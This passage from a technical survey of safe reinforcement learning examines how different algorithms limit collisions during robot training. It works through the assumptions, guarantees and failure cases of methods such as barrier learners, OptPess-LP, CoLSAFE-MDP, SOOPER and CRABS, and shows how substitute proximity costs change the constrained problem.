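If some harm is unavoidable, a good algorithm can at least limit it. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, start with a bandit, a problem in which the learner picks one of several options in each round and its choice has no effect on later rounds. Option $a$ causes damage with an unknown probability $\mu_a$, and the learner observes only whether damage occurred. If the designer tolerates no risk at all, the learner can simply drop each option for good at its first damage. A safe option never causes damage, so the learner never drops one by mistake. An unsafe option fails for the first time on try $m$ with probability $\mu_a(1-\mu_a)^{m-1}$, so the average number of tries until then is

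$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} m\,\mu_a(1-\mu_a)^{m-1}=\frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

Exposure counts every try of an unsafe option, whether or not harm follows. Its expected value is at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over the unsafe options, however long the learner continues. With damage probabilities $\mu_a$ of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the learner makes at most $1+2+10=13$ risky tries and causes at most 3 damage events on average. A fourth option with a damage probability of 1 in 1,000 would raise the bound on risky tries by 1,000 but the bound on damage events by only 1.

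This is far cheaper than estimating a collision rate to within 10%, which takes about 100 collisions. Under zero tolerance one collision proves that an option is unsafe, and the learner doesn't need to know how unsafe. A clean record proves much less. The learner can't tell when it has found the last unsafe option unless it knows the smallest risk $\mu_{\text{low}}$ that an unsafe option could have. If it picks uniformly among the remaining options, and $M$ of the original $K$ are unsafe, it finds them all within an average of at most

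$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}}\big(M+(K-M)\ln(M+1)\big)$$

rounds. For three unsafe options among ten, each with a risk of at least 0.1, this is 127 rounds. The rule also depends on a perfect damage signal, because a bumper switch that fires once by mistake removes a safe option permanently.

One event settles nothing if the designer tolerates some risk, say a damage rate of up to $\mu=0.1$. Castellano and colleagues then use a sequential test, which keeps a running score for each option. The score rises by $\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}$ after each damage event and falls by $\ln\frac{1-\mu+\varepsilon}{1-\mu}$ after each clean try, where $\varepsilon$ is a margin that the designer chooses. The learner drops the option when the score reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$. An option with a rate of $\mu-\varepsilon$ or less then has a chance of at most $\alpha$ of ever being dropped, and the learner drops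 an option with a rate above $\mu$ after an average of at most

$$1+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\varepsilon}}$$

tries. The test gives no assurance about options with rates between $\mu-\varepsilon$ and $\mu$. With $\alpha=0.05$, an option that causes damage slightly more than one time in ten costs the learner the following.

| Designer's tolerance | Average tries before the learner drops the option | Average damage events |
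|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1, with a margin of 0.05 | at most 146 | at most about 15 |
| 0.1, with a margin of 0.01 | at most about 5,070 | at most about 510 |

Enforcing a positive limit, as constrained reinforcement learning normally does, can therefore take many more collisions than enforcing a limit of zero. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the exposure but makes the learner discard more of the safe options. Castellano and colleagues observed this tradeoff in a simulation with 1,000 options.

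### When the damage comes later

A robot can make a collision unavoidable several steps before its bumper switch fires. For example, it might drive onto a ramp that is too slippery to stop on and hit the wall at the bottom three steps later. Castellano and colleagues define the lag of a problem as the largest number of steps that a learner may have to wait before it can observe the damage from an unsafe action.

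Their barrier learner keeps a table $B$ with one entry for each pair of a state and an action. All entries start at 0, which means "presumed safe". After a step from $(s,a)$ to $s'$ with damage $d$, the learner updates

$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\ln(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

Since $\ln 0=-\infty$, an entry drops to $-\infty$ if the step caused damage, or if every action in the next state is already at $-\infty$. The learner never again chooses a state-action pair whose entry is $-\infty$. On the ramp, these entries spread backwards from the wall to the action that led onto the ramp.

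With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, a lag of $\ell$ and no transition probability strictly between 0 and $\rho$, the barrier learner finds every unsafe pair after an average of at most

$$(\ell+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\ln\big(|S||A|+1\big)$$

tries, which is also a limit on its expected exposure. A longer lag means more tries, because the learner can recognise a state as doomed only after it has marked the states that follow.

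In this theorem, the learner may start each try from any state, as in a simulator, so it can test an action halfway down the ramp and stop there, but a real robot on the ramp slides into the wall every time. If each of the three states on the ramp offers eight actions, none of which prevents the crash, a robot that updates only its latest step needs 25 crashes. It needs eight to learn that each state is unsafe, and one more to learn that the action leading onto the ramp is unsafe. If it stores old steps and updates them again after each crash, eight crashes can be enough.

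The designer may instead set a budget of damage events per run and require that the robot never exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show that the robot then has to remember its damage so far. One action earns reward and causes damage, and the other ends the run. With a budget of three, the best policy takes the damaging action three times and then stops. A policy that looks only at the current state has the same chance of taking the damaging action each time, so the only such policy that is sure to stay within the budget stops at once. Adding the remaining budget to the state solves this and turns the problem back into one with zero tolerance, but it requires a table four times as large.

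### Noisy costs and the gap between safe and unsafe

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) assume that each state has a hidden cost between 0 and 1, which the learner observes with random noise on each visit. The cost must stay within a limit $\tau$ at every step. They measure violation as the total excess over $\tau$ across all $T$ training steps, not as a number of collisions, so ten visits to a state whose cost exceeds the limit by 0.1 count as 1.

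Their algorithm presumes that a state is safe until its average reading, less a margin that shrinks with the number of visits, exceeds the limit. It also lists the next states it has seen after each action, and works backwards from the unsafe states to those from which no action is sure to avoid them. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the total violation is, with high probability, at most of order

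$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{S}{G}+S^2AH^2$$

if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a gap $G$. Logarithmic factors come on top.

The term $S/G$ comes from the visits needed to identify each unsafe state. Telling a cost of $\tau+G$ from a cost of $\tau$ through noise of size 1 takes about $1/G^2$ visits, and each visit adds about $G$ to the total violation. Each unsafe state therefore adds about $1/G$ in all before the learner avoids it, so the total hardly depends on the length of training. The proven bound still grows with the number of episodes $K$ through a factor of $\ln(SK/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With 100 states and $\delta=0.05$, going from 1,000 episodes to a million raises this factor by about half.

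The other term, $S^2AH^2$, covers episodes in which an action leads to a state that isn't on the learner's list. The learner's plan then fails, and the rest of the episode may be unsafe. This can happen only once for each combination of step, state, action and next state, but with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps per episode, the term equals 100 million. The total violation can't exceed the number of steps, so the bound is uninformative for the first 100 million steps of training. It describes the worst case, and the algorithm may do much better.

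Xiong and colleagues also prove that the first bound can't be improved much. Any learner that keeps its regret below $HK/24$ on every problem of this kind must incur a violation of order $\sqrt{ST}$ on some problem. Their proof extends the doorway argument to noisy signals. One final state is safe but gives no reward, while the others give reward but exceed the limit by $\Delta$. In each alternative world, exactly one of the rewarding states is within the limit. To get reward, a learner has to visit these states to find out whether one is allowed, and each visit to one that isn't adds $\Delta$ to its violation.

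The proof sets $\Delta$ proportional to $\sqrt{S/T}$, so the difference is smaller when training is longer. Substituting this for $G$ in $S/G$ gives $\sqrt{ST}$. The lower bound doesn't contradict the gap bound, because the proof uses a different problem for each $T$, and the gap in any one problem stays fixed as training continues.

A perfectly recorded binary cost with a limit of zero avoids the statistical part of this difficulty. If a state causes a collision once in 1,000 visits, the gap is only 0.001, but the first collision is enough to show that the state violates the limit, as in the bandit.

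### From a table of states to a moving robot

All these limits on harm depend on the number of options or states, but a robot's position, speed and sensor readings vary continuously, so it almost never meets exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues raise this objection to earlier proofs in which a learner can ask for help and could eventually ask about every state. The objection is just as serious for the barrier learner. If it drops only the exact state where a collision happened, infinitely many others remain, and the robot could repeatedly hit the same pillar a millimetre further along.

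Castellano and colleagues used a grid for a simulated robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second in a 5-by-5-metre square with an obstacle in the middle. They divided each position coordinate into 21 values and the heading and the action into 8 values each, which makes 28,224 state-action pairs. If every move were deterministic and the lag were three steps, the theorem's limit would be about 1.2 million tries. They trained the barrier for two million episodes.

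A second learner then used the barrier to avoid unsafe actions while it learned to reach a goal, and it succeeded in all 100 test runs. An ordinary learner without the barrier succeeded in 49 of 100, even after 50,000 episodes. This comparison shows the benefit of already knowing which actions are unsafe, but doesn't count what it took to learn that. The robot with the barrier also kept further from the obstacle than it had to, probably because one collision anywhere in a cell rules out that action for the whole cell, which is about 25 centimetres wide.

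The grid doesn't scale well either. Halving the cell width in all four quantities multiplies the number of pairs by 16. A robot that has no map and relies on eight laser distances, each with 20 levels, has 25.6 billion states before counting its speed.

A designer can also limit collisions without a grid, by requiring a slow robot that can stop at will to stay at least 25 centimetres from every point where it has collided. Its collision points are then at least 25 centimetres apart, and a room of 5 by 5 metres has space for only about 500 such points, so the robot can never collide more than about 500 times, whatever the layout. However, if it has hit the obstacles on both sides of a passage narrower than 50 centimetres, the rule may stop it from ever going through again, even if it would fit. The limit on collisions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

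Cost critics based on neural networks carry lessons from one state to another without an explicit distance, but nobody can say in advance how far. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, analyse a critic for continuous states and deterministic motion. With $i(s)=1$ in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, it satisfies

$$b(s,a)=i(s)+(1-i(s))\min_{a'}b(s',a').$$

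This resembles the critic used by Srinivasan and colleagues, but it has no discount and uses the safest next action instead of the policy's own. A fatal action therefore keeps a score of 1 no matter how long the violation takes to follow.

Without a discount, the equation has several solutions. One labels every state unsafe, and each of the others identifies a region where the robot can stay safe forever. In practice the network tends to converge to the solution that labels everything unsafe, so Castellano and colleagues also train it on states they already know to be safe. The theorem describes the solutions but doesn't limit how many failures occur before the network reaches one.

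Proofs for continuous states can guarantee zero violations by assuming smoothness. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) shows that if a controller doesn't know the robot's equations of motion, no algorithm can ensure zero violations with a single sample of information. Slightly more is enough if the designer supplies a smooth function that marks out the safe set, but binary cost signals don't include such a function.

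Plaut and colleagues assume that distances between states can be measured, and that what the learner knows about one state holds roughly for nearby states. The learner can ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. It handles infinitely many states, and both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$. The bound on regret grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the dimension of the state space. Halving the bound on regret per step therefore takes 64 times as many steps with two dimensions and about 4 million times as many with ten.

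## Guarantees of violation-free learning and the prior knowledge they assume

The impossibility proofs apply to a learner that starts with no information about danger. Designers usually have something to start from, such as a slow but careful controller, a simulator, or an estimate of how quickly the ground gets steeper. Each supports a different guarantee, and some of these guarantees still allow collisions.

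### A known policy with cost to spare

Suppose we tell the toy robot before training that the detour is strictly safe, meaning its expected cost $c_0$ is below the limit $d$. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* presents OptPess-LP, an algorithm for this case. It applies to problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where each action has an unknown average cost that the learner observes with noise. Binary costs fit this description, since a gap that causes a collision one time in ten has an average cost of 0.1.

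The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state and averages the costs it recorded. It then raises every cost estimate by

$$(1+HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N(s,a)}},\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16\,S^2AHK}{\delta},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of tries, $K$ is the planned number of episodes and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. It raises the reward estimates too, by a larger multiple of the same square root. A rarely tried action therefore has a high estimated reward, which encourages the learner to try it, and a high estimated cost, which limits how often it may.

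Before each episode, the learner computes the safe policy's cost under the raised estimates. If this cost is at least $(d+c_0)/2$, halfway between the policy's true cost and the limit, the learner runs the safe policy again. Otherwise it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest raised reward among policies whose raised cost is within $d$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the raised cost of a policy is never below its true cost, so every policy the learner runs is feasible.

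In the toy example the limit is 0.05 and the detour's true cost is 0. With a million planned episodes and $\delta=0.05$, $Z\approx 20.3$. Even if no detour ends in a collision, the detour's raised cost drops below 0.025 only after about 130,000 runs. The robot may then start to take the gap. Because it has never tried the gap, the gap's raised cost is about 9, and the program lets the robot take it at most about once in 360 runs. Each pass through the gap lowers its raised cost, and the robot moves gradually towards the best feasible policy.

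In this theorem, "zero violation" means that the budget is never exceeded, so collisions can still happen. At the limit of 0.05, a million episodes could include about 50,000 collisions without breaking the guarantee.

A designer who knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost can have the learner run the policy until it has estimated the cost precisely enough. For the detour, that takes about 63,000 runs without a collision. The guarantee no longer holds if the policy's cost is higher than the designer stated, for example because the designer tested the policy in a different building.

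The paper's other algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, assumes the designer knows that a policy with cost $c_0$ exists but not which one it is. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, which makes the multiplier rise sooner. The learner exceeds the limit in early episodes, but the total overrun has a bound that doesn't depend on how long training lasts. Cautious episodes cancel costly ones in this total. With a limit of 0.05, a hundred episodes at an expected cost of 0.1 followed by a hundred at zero give a total overrun of zero.

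Both algorithms can need a very long time to collect enough data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proofs allow

$$\frac{H^4S^3A}{(d-c_0)^2}$$

episodes for this when $d-c_0$ is at most 1. With 100 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and a difference of 1, that is 25 trillion episodes. OptPess-LP may spend all of them repeating the safe policy, while OptPess-PrimalDual may overrun the budget in all of them. These are worst-case bounds, and either algorithm may do much better. The comparison still shows what knowing the policy is worth, since it turns a period of overruns into a period of lost reward.

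### Why these theorems don't cover "never collide"

No policy can have an expected binary cost below zero, so if the designer sets the limit to zero, no strictly safe policy exists and neither theorem applies. The reward bounds also fail, because they divide by $d-c_0$.

The theorems apply again with a small positive limit, but the length of the cautious phase then grows roughly in proportion to $1/d^2$. With a limit of 0.005 and 100 million planned episodes, the toy robot would drive about 16 million detours before first attempting the gap. It could then collide in up to one run in 200.

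To guarantee that a robot never collides, a learning algorithm has to limit which states the robot enters. Knowing the average cost of one policy isn't enough for that, because the average doesn't show which states are dangerous.

### Growing a safe set through smoothness

One way to rule out dangerous states in advance is to start in a small area known to be safe and expand it. The learner takes readings inside the area and works out which neighbouring states must also be safe. SafeOpt introduced this approach for problems where the learner can test any option it has certified as safe. Later methods, including SNO-MDP, extended it to robots that must travel between states. Such a robot can use a safe state only if a safe path leads there and back.

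Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, present a recent version, CoLSAFE-MDP. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, which has to stay at or above a threshold $h$, and the learner gets a noisy reading of it on each visit. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$, a bound on how fast $g$ can change with distance. If $l(s')$ is a lower confidence bound on the safety value of a certified state $s'$, the learner can certify another state $s$ when

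$$l(s')-L\,\|s-s'\|\ \ge\ h.$$

It then adds $s$ to the safe set if it can reach $s$ from the existing set in one step and return through certified states. While exploring, it goes to the state on the edge of the set whose safety value is most uncertain.

For example, a rover might have to avoid slopes above 30°, with its designer assuming that the slope changes by at most 5° per metre. The estimator averages all readings within half a metre, which under this assumption can introduce an error of up to 2.5° however many readings there are. If the estimated slope at one spot is 20°, the true slope there is at most 22.5° once noise has averaged out, so the rover can certify ground up to 1.5 metres away as safe. If the designer doubles the assumed limit to 10° per metre as a precaution, this distance falls to half a metre. If the designer keeps 5° and the slope really changes by up to 10° per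 metre, ground 1.5 metres away could slope at 35° or more, and the rover would still certify it.

Under these assumptions, the rover stays on safe ground at every step of training with probability at least $1-\delta$, a much stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost. In tests on simulated grids and on terrain data from Mars, CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, which need more computation to estimate an unknown function. CoLSAFE-MDP is fast because it keeps running totals for each grid cell, so the time to process a new reading does not grow with the number of earlier readings. However, the rover never reaches safe ground that lies beyond a band of unsafe ground. The theorem also assumes that the outcome of every move is known, so the designer must supply this information.

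Assuming smoothness doesn't help when the only measurement is binary. Let $g$ be 1 in a safe cell and 0 in a cell where the robot collides, on a grid with cells 25 centimetres apart. Since $g$ can differ by 1 between neighbouring cells, the Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least 4 per metre. Even if the robot is certain that its own cell is safe, the lower bound for the next cell is $1-4\times 0.25=0$, which is below any positive threshold, so the safe set never grows beyond its starting cells. Safe-set expansion therefore needs a signal that changes before the robot reaches danger, such as slope.

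### A cautious policy from simulation or old data

Many engineers already have a simulator or a log of earlier driving, and can train a cautious policy with it before the robot starts to learn. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy explore and hands control to the cautious one when the budget is at risk. At step $t$ the robot may take the new policy's action $a_t$ only if

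$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

The sum is the cost so far in the episode. The second term is the predicted discounted cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the cautious policy to the end. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 3, the robot may take an action whose predicted cost is 1.5, but it switches to the cautious policy if the prediction is 2.5.

SOOPER deliberately makes its cost forecast high. It trains several neural networks to predict the robot's motion and adds a penalty to the cost in proportion to their disagreement. The networks disagree in unfamiliar places, so the forecast rises there and the cautious policy takes over sooner. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the robot can explore further.

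The learner practises the task inside its own model, where an episode ends when the cautious policy would take over. It then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would still have earned, so it learns to avoid triggering that policy unless doing so would earn more reward. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the robot kept incurring high costs in simulated cart-pole and race-car tasks.

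Two theorems about SOOPER show that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the cost budget and the average shortfall in reward per episode shrinks towards zero. They assume that the cautious policy respects the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and that the true dynamics are among those models. The cost must also be Lipschitz with a known constant, a condition that a binary cost fails because it jumps from 0 to 1. Several of the simulated experiments, including navigation tasks from Safety Gym, used costs built from binary signals. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks where the simulator used for pretraining differed from the test environment, but the safety theorem doesn't explain those results.

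The hardware trials used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. In five runs with different random seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious one. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cautious policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit.

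The car's cost was its kinetic energy while touching a tyre, plus 1 for leaving the arena, so the signal wasn't binary and a hard crash added more cost than a light touch. Wendl and colleagues report accumulated cost, and a low total could include several gentle contacts. The trials are good evidence that the budget holds on a real machine, but they don't show that the car avoided all collisions.

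A weak fallback slows learning but doesn't necessarily make it unsafe. In a simulated navigation task with a smaller goal than the one used in pretraining, Wendl and colleagues compared the cautious policy with a hand-written braking rule. Both satisfied the limit, but the robot learned more slowly with the braking rule. Robots that had the cautious policy only as a fallback and learned the task from scratch didn't master it within 200 episodes.

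### Barrier certificates

A budget doesn't stop a robot from entering a state where a violation is already unavoidable, such as the slippery ramp in the earlier example. A barrier certificate is a function $h$ over states that excludes these states as well. It has to satisfy three conditions for a given policy $\pi$:

$$h(s_0)\ge 0,\qquad h(s)<0\ \text{ for every unsafe } s,\qquad h(s)\ge 0\ \Rightarrow\ \min_{s'\in\hat T(s,\pi(s))}h(s')\ge 0.$$

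Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that are possible under a learned model. The robot starts where $h$ is at least zero, every step keeps it there, and no unsafe state lies in that region. It therefore never reaches an unsafe state, provided that the true next state is always in $\hat T(s,a)$.

Engineers usually design such functions by hand. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) trains one as a neural network, together with the policy and the model. Its algorithm, CRABS, repeatedly searches the certified region for states from which the model predicts the robot could leave, and adjusts $h$ and the policy to remove them. To explore, the robot samples 100 noisy variants of its policy's action and takes one that the model predicts will keep it inside the region. If none does, it follows the certified policy itself. New data make the model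 more accurate, which allows the region to grow.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a cart that balances a pole. In three of them, the highest rewards lie close to the safety limit. The methods they compared it with had up to several hundred violations per task, and at least 80 even on a simple pendulum. CRABS had none in any of its four runs on each task. The drop "from several hundred to zero" is therefore a difference between methods, not one learner's improvement over time.

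The zero depends on what CRABS has at the start:

- It needs a safe initial policy. Luo and Ma obtained theirs by running an ordinary unconstrained learner for 100,000 steps, checking it every 10,000 steps and keeping the first version that was safe. The zero covers only the training after that stage.
- It needs a hand-made function that marks the unsafe states, here computed from the tilt of the pole and the position of the cart. A bumper switch provides no such function before the first collision.
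- For two of the tasks, the model first trained on 500 safe trajectories, which Luo and Ma produced by adding noise to the initial policy.

The comparison favoured two of the competing methods in one respect, since Luo and Ma gave them 40,000 steps of earlier data, including unsafe steps, and didn't count the violations in that data. A version of CRABS with a fixed, hand-made certificate earned little reward and had many violations, which suggests that much of CRABS's success came from learning the certificate.

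CRABS has no formal guarantee of safety from start to finish. The proof requires a model whose set of predictions always contains the true outcome, and Luo and Ma approximate this with five networks trained on the same data. If all five are wrong in the same way, the robot can leave the safe region without warning. The tasks have only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma found it harder to learn an accurate enough model with more variables.

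The guarantee in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* relies on a barrier function that the designer supplies in advance. The method leaves the robot's controller alone while the barrier value is above a chosen margin. Below that margin, it measures how the state has just been changing and corrects the last control action so that the barrier value rises again. It doesn't need to know how the robot moves without control, but it must know in which directions the controls push the state, and roughly how strongly. It also assumes that the controls can push the state in every direction, which isn't true of a car with only steering and throttle if its state includes position, heading and speed. The correction may also require more force than the motors can produce, in which case the designer needs a wider margin.

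### A safety policy trained beforehand

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train a policy only to avoid failure, then let another policy explore under its protection. They reason that balance works much the same way everywhere, so a robot that has learned not to fall in one place can use that skill in places it has never visited.

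They trained the safety policy in simulation for 2 million steps with a cart-pole and 2.5 million with a drone, restarting from any state they chose. The training signal rose continuously as the robot neared a limit, which gives the learner more information than a binary cost does. The exploring policy then learned to reach different goals, also in simulation, over 500,000 steps with the cart-pole and a million with the drone. At each step, the robot estimated how long the safety policy would need to return it to a small set of stable states, averaging over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. For the cart-pole, the safety policy took over when this estimate exceeded 70 steps and handed control back when it fell below 30.

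The cart-pole had at most 27 failures in any of its 12 training runs, the drone had at most 7 in any of its 9, and some runs had none. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the worst cart-pole run had a failure in no more than about one episode in 37. An ordinary goal-reaching learner failed far more often, but it reached about 98% of the cart-pole goals, compared with about 70% for the protected learner. Some goals were so close to the limits that the safety policy kept the cart from reaching them.

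The remaining failures depended strongly on the pretraining. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart-pole and used each in three runs. One policy had no failures in any run, while the worst had more than 25. In every cart-pole failure the safety policy was already in control, so the robot had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical case, the critics' risk estimates differed widely just before the failure, a sign that pretraining had rarely covered those states.

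Earlier switching can prevent the failures while reducing performance. With both cart-pole thresholds at 30 steps, no run failed, but the robot reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but failed often. The drone behaved differently and was safest when the two thresholds were equal. A designer would therefore have to tune the thresholds for each robot, and tuning them by trial on a real robot would cause failures.

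### Assumptions, guarantees and failure cases

| Method | What the designer must supply | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A policy whose expected cost is below the limit | No budget overrun, with high probability; collisions can occur | A limit of zero, or a policy less safe than the designer believes |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy | A total overrun that doesn't grow with the length of training | A limit of zero; in large problems the bound is too loose to be useful |
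| CoLSAFE-MDP | A safe starting area, the outcome of every move, and a bound on how fast safety changes | No unsafe state at any step, with high probability | A bound that is too small; with a binary signal the safe area can't grow |
| SOOPER | A cautious policy that respects the limit under every plausible model | No budget overrun, with high probability; collisions can occur | Real dynamics outside the plausible models; the theorem excludes binary costs |
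| CRABS | A safe initial policy and a function that marks unsafe states | None formally; no violations in simulated tasks with two to four state variables | Errors that all the learned models share |
| Correction with a known barrier function | The barrier function and the directions in which the controls push | No violations at any time | Controls that can't push the state in every direction, or motors that are too weak |
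| Pretrained safety policy | A simulator that can restart anywhere, and a continuous danger signal | None formally; 0 to 27 failures per run | States that pretraining rarely covered |

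## Analysis of how a substitute cost changes the problem

Safe sets and barrier functions need a signal that changes before the robot reaches danger. The toy robot's laser range finder can provide one if the designer makes the cost depend on distance. The robot then learns from near misses as well as collisions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a proximity cost in highway-merging simulations because collisions are rare in short runs, while small separations happen often enough to show a change in safety.

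The robot then solves a different problem from the one the designer intended. The designer can work out much of the difference from the cost formula before training starts.

### Four substitute costs

Let $z_t$ be the clearance at step $t$, the distance in metres between the robot's body and the nearest obstacle. Let $v_t$ be the closing speed, the rate at which the clearance is shrinking, or 0 if it isn't shrinking. The designer chooses a margin $m$ and, for the speed-aware cost, a time $k$. With $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the costs are

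$$\begin{aligned}
\text{margin cost:}\quad & \mathbf 1[z_t\le m]\\
\text{graded cost:}\quad & \max(0,\ 1-z_t/m)\\
\text{approach cost:}\quad & \max(0,\ z_{t-1}-z_t)\\
\text{speed-aware cost:}\quad & \mathbf 1[z_t\le m+k\,v_t]
\end{aligned}$$

A margin cost is still binary, but it also records near misses. For example, *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) labels a step of simulated highway driving unsafe when the car comes within a distance of 0.2 of another vehicle. Many ground robots already plan with a graded cost. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023), a survey of open-source navigation software, describes a map layer whose cost decays exponentially with distance from obstacles, and recommends a smooth decay over one that is steep only near them. He and colleagues tested the approach cost. The speed-aware cost is a simplified form of the safety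 index that Ma and colleagues use.

The table shows what each cost adds on a single step of 0.1 seconds, with $m=0.2$ metres and $k=0.4$ seconds.

| Situation | Binary | Margin | Graded | Approach | Speed-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning on a pillar without moving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving along a wall, 0.15 m away | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Heading for a wall 0.5 m away at 1 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
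| Heading for a wall 0.5 m away at 2 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

### Adding a term under the same limit

Suppose the designer keeps the binary cost $c$, adds a non-negative term $\Delta$ and leaves the limit $d$ alone. Expected totals add up, so

$$J_{c+\Delta}(\pi)=J_c(\pi)+J_\Delta(\pi)\ \ge\ J_c(\pi).$$

Any policy that keeps the combined cost within $d$ also keeps the collision cost within $d$, so using the combined cost can remove policies from the feasible set but cannot add any that collide too often. Achiam and colleagues use this property in CPO, where they constrain a larger cost than the original.

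In the toy example, suppose each pass through the gap adds a near-miss cost of 0.1 to the expected collision cost of 0.1. With a budget of 0.05, the robot can take the gap in only a quarter of its runs instead of half. Its average reward falls from 9 to 8.5, and its average number of collisions per run falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

The smaller set may contain no policy that does the task. A robot 0.5 metres wide has 0.15 metres of clearance on each side when it is centred in a doorway 0.8 metres wide. With a margin of 0.2 metres and a limit of zero, it can never go through. If the limit is 0.05 and the passage takes 12 steps, it can go through at most once in 240 episodes on average. A margin of 0.1 metres would let it pass as long as it stays within 5 centimetres of the centre line.

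This problem also arises in robot navigation. *Using Lidar Intensity for Robot Navigation* (2023) explains that widening every obstacle equally on the robot's map can close narrow passages and freeze the robot, while not widening them at all lets it drive close enough to collide. Its method widens obstacles mainly in the direction opposite to the robot's goal and only slightly in other directions.

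If the detour also passes close to a pillar and adds 0.1 per run, neither route fits the budget. A Lagrange multiplier then grows without bound, and CPO takes only cost-reducing steps. Violations can still stop, as they did in training by He and colleagues, even though the combined cost never came down to its limit of zero.

The argument also requires a limit on the substitute cost. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts a graded term from the reward of a robot arm that moves among pillars, along with a collision penalty and 0.05 per step for time. With no limit, the graded term only penalizes closeness, so a path that saves enough time can earn a higher total reward however little clearance it leaves, even none.

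### Replacing the binary cost

Without the binary cost, the assurance holds only if the substitute is at least as large as the binary cost on every step. The margin cost meets this condition because the clearance at contact is zero, which is below the margin. The graded cost also meets it because it equals 1 at contact. If the graded cost is instead written in metres, as $\max(0,\ m-z_t)$, it equals only 0.2 at contact when $m=0.2$. A limit of 25 then allows 125 steps of contact per episode, compared with 25 under the binary cost.

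The approach cost, which adds up how far the robot moves towards pillars, fails because it can be higher for a safe drive than for a collision. A robot that starts 0.3 metres from a pillar and drives into it has a cost of 0.3. A robot that comes a metre closer to each of ten pillars, and turns away every time, has a cost of 10. Any limit that allows the safe drive therefore also allows the collision.

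Even a graded cost that equals 1 at contact no longer prevents collisions if the designer raises the limit enough to let the robot use the doorway. With a margin of 0.2 metres, 20 steps in the doorway at a clearance of 0.15 metres add $20\times 0.25=5$ to the episode's cost. A robot that drives straight at a pillar at 5 centimetres per step adds $0.25+0.5+0.75+1=2.5$ before the episode ends. A limit of 5 therefore makes a policy that collides in every episode feasible.

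The cause is the summation, which lets many mild steps outweigh one serious one. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a car must keep a safe distance at every moment, because a collision can happen in a single step. They constrain the worst step instead of the total. With $h(s)=m-z$, the worst future value under a policy satisfies

$$V_h(s)=\max\{h(s),\ V_h(s')\},$$

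where $s'$ is the next state and the motion is deterministic. The worst value is 0.05 in the doorway and 0.2 at a collision, however many steps either takes, so a threshold of 0.1 separates them. When the limit is zero and the cost is never negative, limiting the sum and limiting the worst step come to the same thing.

### Distance without speed

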